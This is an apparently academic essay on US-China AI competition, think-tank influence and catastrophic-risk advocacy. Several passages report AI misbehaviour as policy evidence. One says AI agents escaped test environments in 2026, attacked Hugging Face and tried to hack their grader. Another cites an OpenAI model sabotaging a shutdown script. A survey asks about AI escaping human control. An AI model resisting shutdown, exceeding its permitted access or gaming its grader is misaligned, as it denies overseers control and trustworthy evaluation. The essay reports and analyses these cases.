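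Haas also explains that experts in an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. In one study in the special issue, whale biologists, industry managers and environmental campaigners all tried to influence the rules on whaling, but only the biologists count as an epistemic community.

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith describe a looser alliance, the advocacy coalition, which can include politicians, officials and lobbyists as well as researchers. Its members don't need a common standard of evidence, but according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions*, they share basic values, causal assumptions and a view of the problem, and they coordinate their work over time.

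Members of a discourse coalition need even less in common. Powerbase's *Discourse coalition* quotes Maarten Hajer's definition of the term as a set of "story lines", the people who tell them and the practices that conform to them. Members need never meet, and they can mean different things by the same story.

The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci held that every major class produces its own intellectuals, who work out that class's aims and present them as everyone's interest. These intellectuals may be learned and sincere. A follower of Gramsci would expect an analyst who calls American primacy a public good to be expressing what the security establishment and its suppliers already want.

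These concepts lead to different expectations about how the analysts would behave under pressure:

| Concept | What members share | If evidence turned against them | If the government changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim | They would revise their advice or withdraw | They would keep giving the same advice |
| Interest group | A stake or a cause | They would look for another argument | They would keep lobbying |
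| Advocacy coalition | Core beliefs and coordinated work | They would give up details and keep the core | They would try Congress, the courts or the next administration |
| Discourse coalition | A story | They would interpret the story differently | They would apply the story to the new policy |
| Gramsci's intellectuals | Ties to a ruling group | They would do what the group needed | They would follow the group, or split if it split |

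### The four criteria applied

Haas requires recognised expertise before any of the four criteria matter. The analysts clearly have it on defence, and many have it on China or the chip industry. Their claim to expertise is weaker on AI itself. Graylin complains on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that most people in Washington have never worked in the industry. But a lack of laboratory experience shouldn't disqualify them. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises earlier research for looking almost entirely at scientists, and Haas's definition can include economists and engineers.

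The Washington analysts meet the shared-values criterion for an epistemic community. Nearly all of them would rather see the United States ahead than China, including those who dislike the competition frame. David Edelman rejects the idea of a race on the Brookings podcast, but still says that the United States needs to stay at the technological frontier "without question". However, Haas thought that members of an epistemic community were united by "cosmopolitan beliefs of promoting collective betterment". Wanting to keep the United States ahead fits that description only if the rest of the world also gains from American leadership. Many analysts in Washington believe it does, but those in Paris and Seoul are less sure.

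The analysts share some causal beliefs about chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that export controls are about AI and only incidentally about semiconductors. It puts the number of graphics processors used to train GPT-4 in 2023 at 25,000 and cites experts who think the number could reach millions by 2030. Kyle Chan, a sceptic about the race, agrees that the controls are slowing Chinese developers in the near term. So did speakers at an event described in *How China Builds AI Power*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank. Both Chan and the speakers add that the controls have pushed China to invest in replacements. The analysts still dispute which effect will be larger in ten years.

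The analysts no longer agree when the subject is AI as a whole. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan takes these figures as a reason to look at the other things Chinese companies are competing on, whereas someone who believes in a race to AGI would take them as proof that the United States is winning. Graylin goes further and argues that better algorithms now bring larger gains than more compute. These analysts use the same data but have different theories of what makes a country powerful, so they do not meet the second criterion on AI in general.

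Shared tests of validity are the criterion for an epistemic community that the analysts meet least well. Some of the most important evidence is classified, so outside analysts can't check it and officials can dismiss critics for not having seen it. Outside readers may review a long report, but they usually don't review commentaries and testimony, which reach officials sooner. Analysts also seldom attach a date and a probability to a forecast, and hardly anyone goes back to score the forecasts that have them. Estimates of how many chips Huawei will make in a given year are an exception.

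Graylin cites a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which a Chinese food-delivery company released in 2026. By Graylin's account, the company trained it entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips and came within months of the American frontier. Graylin thinks this "really changes the equation" for a policy of denying chips. A defender of the policy could answer that one model on 50,000 inferior chips shows how scarce good ones are. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the field has no agreed test for choosing between them. The IST speakers preferred to treat the controls as part of a long contest over adaptation rather than ask simply whether they were "working" or "failing". That is a sensible way to describe a complicated policy, but it makes failure harder to define.

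Most of the analysts share a policy aim on chips, which is one test of an epistemic community. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues for denying China advanced technology because Beijing wants it for its armed forces. McGuire and the AEI scholars want much the same policy. The opposition is small but well informed. The Asia Society criticizes the controls on chipmaking tools, the part of the policy with the widest support. It warns that the 2022 rules will "cripple" American toolmakers, and cites a New York Federal Reserve study that found export controls impose significant costs on the companies whose technology they are meant to protect.

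For AI in general, "stay ahead" is too vague to count as a common aim, because one group would spend the next billion dollars on a crash programme for AGI and another on community colleges.

### Dissent inside the think tanks

The boldest dissent from a defence-oriented institution is CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen, director of the think tank's Futures Lab. They argue for restraint, the view that the United States is already very secure and should avoid most foreign military commitments. On this view, a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to threaten American territory. Lonergan and Jensen conclude that "China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat", and that Washington could rely less on trade restrictions and more on partnerships with the countries that supply chips and minerals.

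Their argument depends heavily on nuclear deterrence, which they think will keep the United States safe whoever leads in AI. But people who fear a decisive Chinese advantage think AI might weaken deterrence, for example by finding hidden submarines or disabling the systems that control missiles. Lonergan and Jensen don't address that possibility. Their argument about the supply chain is stronger. China processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths and controls 98 percent of the gallium supply, and it briefly restricted exports of critical minerals during a trade dispute, so a policy of denial invites retaliation.

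Even in dissent, Lonergan and Jensen accept part of the competition frame, and a hawk could accept most of what they propose. They want the United States to "strive to be the global leader in AI", and they support lighter regulation, cheap energy and more military drones to replace expensive personnel.

CSIS has no single position. It published the case for restraint, the paper on export controls and AGI, and Wessner's argument that controls can't secure lasting leadership. Carnegie and Brookings employ analysts who doubt that China is racing for AGI. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank founded in 2019 to oppose military intervention, publishes *Responsible Statecraft*, which treats much of the talk about beating China as a sales pitch.

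Haas expected experts in an epistemic community to argue, sometimes fiercely, until they reached a new consensus. The analysts rarely reach one, because they have no agreed tests for settling their arguments. Congressional committees invite the sceptics and large think tanks employ them, which counts against the idea that donors or officials dictate what analysts may say.

### The arms controllers at RAND

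Analysts this close to the Pentagon can still form an epistemic community. The best example comes from the history of nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s a group of strategists and scientists at RAND, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a new theory of nuclear safety. Many of them worked on government contracts, and several later took jobs under Kennedy.

They reasoned that each superpower would be safest if neither could gain by striking first, which required both to have weapons that could survive an attack and hit back. They therefore thought missile defences could endanger even the country that built them. If one side could shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left after a surprise attack, it would be more tempted to strike, and the enemy would have more reason to strike before it lost the chance. So the superpowers, though enemies, had a common interest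 in limiting missile defences.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, published in the same special issue as Haas's essay, Emanuel Adler (1992) credits this group with a key role in creating an understanding of arms control that both superpowers shared. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so leaders had to base their expectations on the experts' theories and abstract models. The strategists also met Soviet scientists at private conferences. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the argument on the grounds that defence was moral. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that limited such defences to two sites each.

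Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. By 1972 the United States had begun to build its own missile defence, and an unlimited competition with a richer country would have been expensive. But the strategists' theory explains why Moscow came to see a limit specifically on defences as a way to reduce the danger. Adler's case is strong because the experts' advice was so unwelcome, as it required each government to leave most of its own cities undefended. The Soviet government also had no reason to agree just to please RAND.

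The arms controllers had no experimental proof either, but they had a common method. They could use game theory and calculations of how many missiles would survive an attack to check each other's reasoning, even when they disagreed about Soviet intentions. The lack of experimental proof therefore doesn't fully explain why AI analysts have weak tests of validity. RAND's model of when a head start becomes permanent is a step towards a similar method for AI, but few analysts use it to argue with each other.

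The competition frame has no success comparable to the missile-defence treaty. Analysts who use it are asking American officials to outdo a rival, which most officials find natural. The nearest equivalent is the AI commission's proposal that the United States promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control and seek the same promise from Russia and China. Biden and Xi jointly endorsed the principle in November 2024. The commission may have helped, but agreeing required little of either government because neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles.

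### Whether influence is only agreement

The case against the analysts' independence can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials know what they want before they consult experts.
2. Experts disagree, so officials can choose among them.
3. Officials choose experts who support what they already want.
4. Experts with other views do not change the policy.
5. So what looks like influence is only agreement.

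Edelman, who worked in the Obama White House, gives some support to premise 1. On the Brookings podcast, he describes the race as "a rationalization of policy, sort of a post facto", and doubts that it drives most American decisions. But the premise assumes that a government has a single aim. In 2022 the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the National Security Council disagreed about the chip ban, and an argument that strengthens one department against another can change the result.

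In *The Quiet Power Behind Policy*, Gilman calls it "too cynical" to see policy intellectuals as merely legitimising decisions, because they also influence which problems officials think are worth solving. This claim is plausible for AI, since few officials in 2015 would have listed Chinese machine learning among their main worries. It is also very hard to disprove, because someone can trace anything an official wants to an article the official might have read.

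Nobody disputes premise 2, and there is good evidence for premise 3. War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, reports that presidents enlist think tanks to vouch for ambitious policies, and work more often with groups that favour intervention than with advocates of restraint. Ifri (2025), a French foreign-policy institute, finds that newer and more radical think tanks supplied many officials to the second Trump administration. A survey in *What Do Think Tanks Think?* (2019) found think-tank employees 0.47 standard deviations more hawkish than professors of international relations. If opinions in both groups follow a bell curve, the average think-tank employee is more hawkish than about 68 percent of the professors. The difference shrinks after controlling for political ideology, which suggests that part of it comes from who goes to work at think tanks. The survey covered foreign policy in general,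 so its results may not hold for people who study AI.

*Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making* (McCourt 2022) offers the closest parallel to the AI case. McCourt asks why Washington moved from engagement, which sought to draw China into trade and international institutions, to strategic competition. He attributes the change less to a rational response to Chinese behaviour than to a shift in the views of key people in government and among China experts. If he is right, ideas matter a great deal, because the policy depended on what those people believed. But his account also supports premise 3, because a government can change the views it hears by changing the people it listens to.

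Trump's decisions on chip sales in 2025 and 2026 are a good test of the whole argument, because they departed from a policy that most security analysts supported. Many analysts protested, whereas if they existed to justify official decisions, they should have found reasons to approve of the sales or at least gone quiet. Phenomenal World (2025), a magazine about political economy, reports that security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to call the loosening of controls "a strategic misstep". David Feith, a former Trump official, said in testimony published by the Hudson Institute that recent export-control policy had "not been equal to that task" of preserving the American advantage in compute.

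The analysts were therefore not mouthpieces for the administration, but they also failed to stop it from approving the H200 sales, as premise 4 predicts. They had seemed powerful in 2022, when the president wanted a tough policy. Their reports and reasoning had hardly changed since then, so the difference in their success probably had more to do with who was in office.

In the thesis *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) finds a similar pattern among researchers who worry about AI safety. Kalish argues that they had many of the attributes of an epistemic community but little lasting influence on policy, because their advice conflicted with great-power competition.

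However, the chip decisions don't prove that experts only follow. Feith could point out that Trump's AI plan called for denying advanced compute to adversaries, and that Trump had said the best chips should not go to China. Analysts had helped make that the official position, which gave them a standard for criticising the exceptions. They also had proposals for a remote-access rule ready when the Megaspeed scandal led the Commerce Department to issue one. Haas expected crises to create such openings, and a government in a hurry tends to use existing proposals.

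Gramsci's followers could also explain the protests by saying that the ruling group had split, with chip sellers and trade negotiators on one side and the security agencies and many members of Congress on the other, and that each analyst stayed loyal to a faction. The suggestion isn't absurd, since several of the critics were former officials who might hope to serve again. But an account that treats both obedience and rebellion as service to the powerful can't be tested by looking at what analysts do. It is more useful to identify which part of the state agreed with the critics. In 2026 it was largely Congress, though the president who overruled the critics was also acting for the state.

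### A community on chips, a story about AI

Haas observed that economists as a whole are a profession, while a school such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community. Similarly, security analysts as a whole have no common theory of AI, but the specialists who worked out the controls on chipmaking tools around 2020 come close to Haas's definition. They wanted democracies to stay ahead, and they agreed that a few machines were the bottleneck. They traced the supply chain and counted who could make each part, a method others could check. They fell short mainly by not specifying in advance what result would show that the policy had failed.

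Once several of the analysts entered the White House, the group looked more like an advocacy coalition. It included officials, legislators and former officials at think tanks, who worked together for years on new rules and closing loopholes in the old ones. When the executive branch stopped taking their advice, they turned to Congress, as members of such a coalition would.

For AI as a whole, Hajer's concept of a discourse coalition fits best. Nvidia, Anthropic, the Pentagon and most think-tank reports all say that America must stay ahead of China. They can keep agreeing on this, despite disagreeing about what being ahead means and what would achieve it, because the claim leaves both questions open.

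## Competition with catastrophic-risk experts for government attention

The claim that America must stay ahead of China leaves out the possibility that AI harms both countries, whichever one leads. Catastrophic-risk experts worry mainly that advanced AI could cause mass harm or escape human control, and they compete with security analysts for the attention of the same officials and legislators.

### Why attention is scarce

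Congress passes few laws on AI outside the annual defence act. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, as saying "Congress is slow, and these days it's slower than usual." Chaudhry suggested looking at what the executive branch can do with its existing powers.

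Committee time is also short. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony, and two of the six dealt with journalism and election deepfakes.

The main civilian office for testing advanced models is the Commerce Department centre that measured how far DeepSeek lagged behind American models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Time its staff spend comparing Chinese models with American ones is not available for testing whether an American model resists shutdown.

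### Why governments prefer a rival

The two camps start from different threats and so ask governments for different things:

| | Competition frame | Catastrophic-risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | The Chinese party-state | AI that escapes control, and anyone who misuses it |
| Success | The United States stays ahead | No catastrophe, whoever leads |
| Usual remedy | Deny China chips; build and field AI faster | Test models before release; slow down if they are unsafe |
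| American AI companies | Partners who need support | A possible source of the disaster |

The competition frame suits a government much better than the catastrophic-risk frame because officials can name an adversary. The Commerce Department can license chip exports, the Pentagon can buy drones and the intelligence agencies can watch Chinese laboratories, all with existing staff, legal powers and budgets. No department has comparable tools for an AI that escapes control. Officials can also show success more easily by reporting that China is still seven months behind, whereas they would have nothing to report if careful testing prevented a catastrophe.

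Voters also value American leadership in AI. In spring 2025, researchers asked 2,000 Americans to rate its importance from 0 to 10. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent gave it at least a 6 and 37 percent gave it a 10. Concern about a Chinese lead was just as high. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, so RAND infers that the worry comes from general attitudes to China.

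RAND also concludes that the public seems to want winning the race to be a top national priority. The survey questions can't show that, because respondents didn't have to rank leadership against other priorities. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. If neither that figure nor RAND's changed much in two years, at least a third of Americans hold both views. A politician could therefore find public support for either frame.

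The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both experts on catastrophic risk, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Both had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, acknowledged that experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes American values and interests. Senator Chris Coons, for example, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and Nvidia's chief scientist spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead". But Blumenthal dismissed a pause on the grounds that AI had become a gold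 rush, which is more about companies than about China. Here the belief that nobody can stop AI seems to have hurt the experts' proposal more than the rivalry with China did. Leach looked for ideas that served the industry and did not count how often each came up, so the study shows that senators voiced these beliefs but not how much the beliefs mattered.

Framing AI as a competition with China has affected catastrophic-risk experts in three ways. Governments have pushed the experts' concerns aside, security analysts have restated those concerns in their own terms, and the two groups have backed the same policy for different reasons.

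### Displacement: the safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) quoted Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the new centre would study foreign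 influence through "adversaries' AI systems" and "demonstrable risks", with examples that included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons but not loss of control.

The displacement was only partial. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons or hacking are useful to both camps, and the British institute kept its work on loss of control. The clearest change was in what CAISI publicised, since its best-known reports compared Chinese models with American ones.

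Safety returned to the agenda after several AI models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and attacked real systems. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei recounts that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

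Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. The accord is voluntary. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* adds that Trump used the occasion to back more data centres and to rename AI "Super Intelligence".

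The government's capacity to check the companies did not grow to match. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. CAISI then got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. The centre's silence also hurts the China analysts, because they relied on its tests of Chinese models.

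### Absorption: catastrophe as a security problem

In June 2024 Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of CNAS tried to interest security officials in AI catastrophes. They rank crises by how well governments can cope. They define a catastrophe as a crisis that demands the highest level of state response and at first overwhelms it, causing large losses of life or wealth. An existential disaster would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

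Drexel and Withers ask officials to concentrate on catastrophes, which they consider less speculative and closer in time. Their examples are biological weapons, financial meltdowns caused by AI trading, and accidental exchanges of fire caused by automated command systems. Officials already have staff and plans for these, so they can accept the argument without adopting new beliefs about superintelligence. The list of technical problems that could lead to a catastrophe still includes much of the safety researchers' agenda, such as loss of control and "specification gaming", in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

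The main change is in who is likely to cause the disaster. CNAS calls the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated part of the problem. It attributes this likelihood to Beijing's rapid push to advance AI, its poor handling of past crises, and its censorship of news about accidents. The recommendations include better domestic testing of models and planning for AI catastrophes abroad that could reach the United States.

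The incidents of 2026 fit poorly with the claim that the worst accidents will happen in China, because most of the known ones involved American companies, though Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped a test environment. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and if China does censor news of accidents, outsiders would hear mostly about American ones. Even so, American companies have the most capable models, so the claim holds only if poor management in China adds more risk than greater capability does in the United States. Drexel and Withers make a reasonable case that China manages crises badly, but they wrote before anyone could compare how the two countries' laboratories handled escapes.

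### Alliance: chips and a slower frontier

The camps agree most on chip controls. Hawks support them to weaken China. Many catastrophic-risk experts want governments to control compute, an approach they call compute governance, because any developer needs a great deal of computing power to train a dangerous model. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the chip controls, names compute governance as one of the controls' two main sources.

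People can support export controls while disagreeing about China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes mainly about catastrophic risk, supports the controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology* but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. He would presumably accept limits on American chips that most hawks would reject.

Dario Amodei has tried to turn the overlap into a single programme. In September 2026 the Anthropic chief executive proposed three steps:

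1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps its export controls on China.

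Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a lot from studying them. He argues that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

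Rhodium Group infers that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that American models are seven months ahead, that both countries are advancing at the same speed, and that American companies then drop to half speed. China catches up after 14 months. In that time the Americans make seven months' worth of progress, which gives them seven extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total delay by the time China catches up is still seven months, the same as the original lead.

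That is less than the year or two Amodei wants. If export controls also slowed China to three-quarters of its current speed, American companies could run at half speed for 28 months before losing the lead, and would gain 14 months. This calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models, they would slow down whenever the Americans did, and the case for tighter controls would be weaker.

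Critics fault the plan for different reasons. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", since Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies regulate themselves and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, responded favourably to the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

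Opponents of the chip controls already treat China hawks and catastrophic-risk experts as one camp. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, David Sacks called it a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, according to Rhodium Group. But the two groups agree only on China policy, and a hawk who accepts Amodei's export controls can still reject his limits on American companies.

### What security practitioners think

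Catastrophic-risk experts have long suspected that many people in the security establishment share their worries. The best evidence is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey and was a partner in the project.

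IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people, 16 of them in interviews, each answered more than 70 questions. IST offered each person $150. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former National Security Council directors.

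| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to American security | Adversarial misuse 72%; disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| When human-level AI will arrive | Median 2032 |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
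| Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in return for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% of respondents said under 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
| Speed or safety | 38% balanced; 32% leaned towards safety; 29% leaned towards speed |
| Effect of AI on the risk of escalation with China | 54% said it would rise; 7% said it would fall |
| Arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% in favour; 10% against; 17% uncertain |

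The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), announced that a majority of national security experts put the risk of catastrophe at or above the most they would accept in pursuing AI leadership. The figure was 61 percent, but it covered only the 56 people who gave numbers for both the risk and their tolerance. That is about 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took the survey.

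"At or above" also combines two groups. Forty-five percent of the 56 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and 16 percent chose the same range for both. Someone who picked "one to five percent" twice might think the risk is two percent and accept a risk of four percent, so only the 45 percent, a minority, clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the risk estimate covers catastrophes from any country's AI, while the limit covers only the risk respondents would accept for pursuing leadership. A respondent could put the total risk at 10 percent, think that American restraint would reduce it only to 9, and accept no more than 5 percent for leadership. That person counts towards the 61 percent but might still want the United States to pursue leadership, because doing so adds only one percentage point of risk. A better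 question would have asked how much risk the pursuit of leadership adds.

The press release also states that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33 percent is the median probability, so half the respondents gave that figure or less. Mauro records that the lead author went further at the launch and called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, which a median of 33 percent does not support.

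A sample of this kind can show that some experienced security officials are seriously worried about AI and what reasons they give, but not how common the worry is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably reached too many people who already cared about AI risk. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias, although the foreword suggests that the size of this sample guarded against it.

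Results that go against that lean are more convincing. Even these respondents named adversarial misuse as a top threat almost twice as often as the gradual loss of human agency, and nearly as many leaned towards speed as towards safety. Evidently, the competition frame strongly influences security officials who take catastrophe seriously. But the survey closed just before the Hugging Face attack, so opinions may have changed since.

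### The case against arms control

The practitioners' support for arms control is much less popular among hawks. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, make the fullest recent case against it:

1. China would cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese ones could ignore it.
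2. China is behind, so a general slowdown would help it catch up.
3. Nobody could verify compliance. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see.
4. Earlier agreements failed. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms treaties, while the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s helped some countries towards nuclear weapons.
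5. The United States should therefore deny its adversaries chips, tools, software and talent, and move as fast as it can.

Dodge and Hochberg's strongest argument is about verification, because a treaty that limits what models do would be very hard to check. But they also say that inspectors can't limit computing time, and then propose strict controls on cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". A government that can track chips well enough to deny them has part of what it needs to verify a limit on them. It would still lack access to Chinese factories and data centres, so this objection weakens their argument but doesn't defeat it. They admit that some restricted chips would get through their controls too, and cite three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

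The history is more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty still had value because the United States could see the cheating. A secret training run would be harder to find than a radar, which is a good reason to start with limits that are easier to check or that neither side gains much by breaking.

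Arms control also does not have to cover all of AI. In the IST survey, 96 percent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a far narrower rule than a limit on training. Respondents were more willing to try agreements than to rely on them. Several who gave conditional answers on arms control doubted that anyone could enforce it, and the group rated international coordination the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk.

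Dodge and Hochberg's argument is weakest on loss of control. They cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even after an explicit instruction to allow it. They take this as a sign that AI is developing, in layman's terms, "a mind of its own", and argue that the technology should therefore be kept from spreading. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of the paper.) But export controls can't protect the United States from a model that an American company builds. If AI does resist shutdown, the country that moves fastest will probably face the problem first, and Dodge and Hochberg don't explain how it would cope.

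## Whether the frame creates the race it describes

Dodge and Hochberg assume that China is determined to race and ask how the United States should respond. Other writers think China's determination depends partly on what Americans say and do. If these writers are right, security analysts' own advice has produced some of the evidence they cite for a race.

### Securitization and the security dilemma

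Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. In the theory Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, someone with authority announces a threat to the survival of something people value, an audience accepts the claim, and the government then takes measures the public would normally reject. With AI, commissions and officials warned that American power was at stake, both parties in Congress largely agreed, and the government stopped companies from selling commercial chips to willing buyers. Governments can securitize real dangers as easily as imaginary ones, so showing that the US government has securitized AI doesn't show that it is wrong about China.

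In a security dilemma, the steps a country takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, and the rival's response then threatens the first country. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI meets at least the second condition, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's.

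Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that because AI is hard to count and test, two governments may disagree about which is stronger. James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, because he expects countermeasures to defeat the attempt. Rendall and his co-authors reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

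A security dilemma exists only if both governments mainly want to be safe. If Beijing wants dominance whatever Washington does, American restraint would only make that easier to achieve.

### The self-fulfilling argument

Critics of the competition frame combine the two theories. In their account, American officials call AI a race and restrict China's access to chips to win it. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back, so they put more money and political effort into chips and AI. American analysts then cite the Chinese effort as proof that there was already a race, and recommend tighter controls. The Chicago thesis made a similar argument about the phrase "arms race" alone, calling its use a performative act.

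The early steps are easy to document. In March 2023, months after the chip rule and Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In December 2024, one day after Washington extended its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

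In these events, Beijing reacted more to what the American government did than to what analysts wrote. The argument is therefore stronger against the controls than against the analysts' vocabulary, although that vocabulary helped win support for the controls.

### An illustrative game

A small game with invented payoffs shows what the argument depends on. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Each country's payoff is:

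| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance, in one country's opinion, that its rival will race. Its expected payoffs are:

*holding back: 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p*

*racing: 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p*

Holding back is better when 4 − 4*p* is greater than 3 − *p*, that is, when *p* is below one third.

Suppose both countries start by putting the chance that the other will race at 20 percent. Holding back is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back and get 4. If American speeches and export controls raise Beijing's estimate to 40 percent, holding back is worth 2.4 to Beijing and racing 2.6. Beijing races, and Washington sees this and races too. Each gets 2, and each can now say it judged the other correctly.

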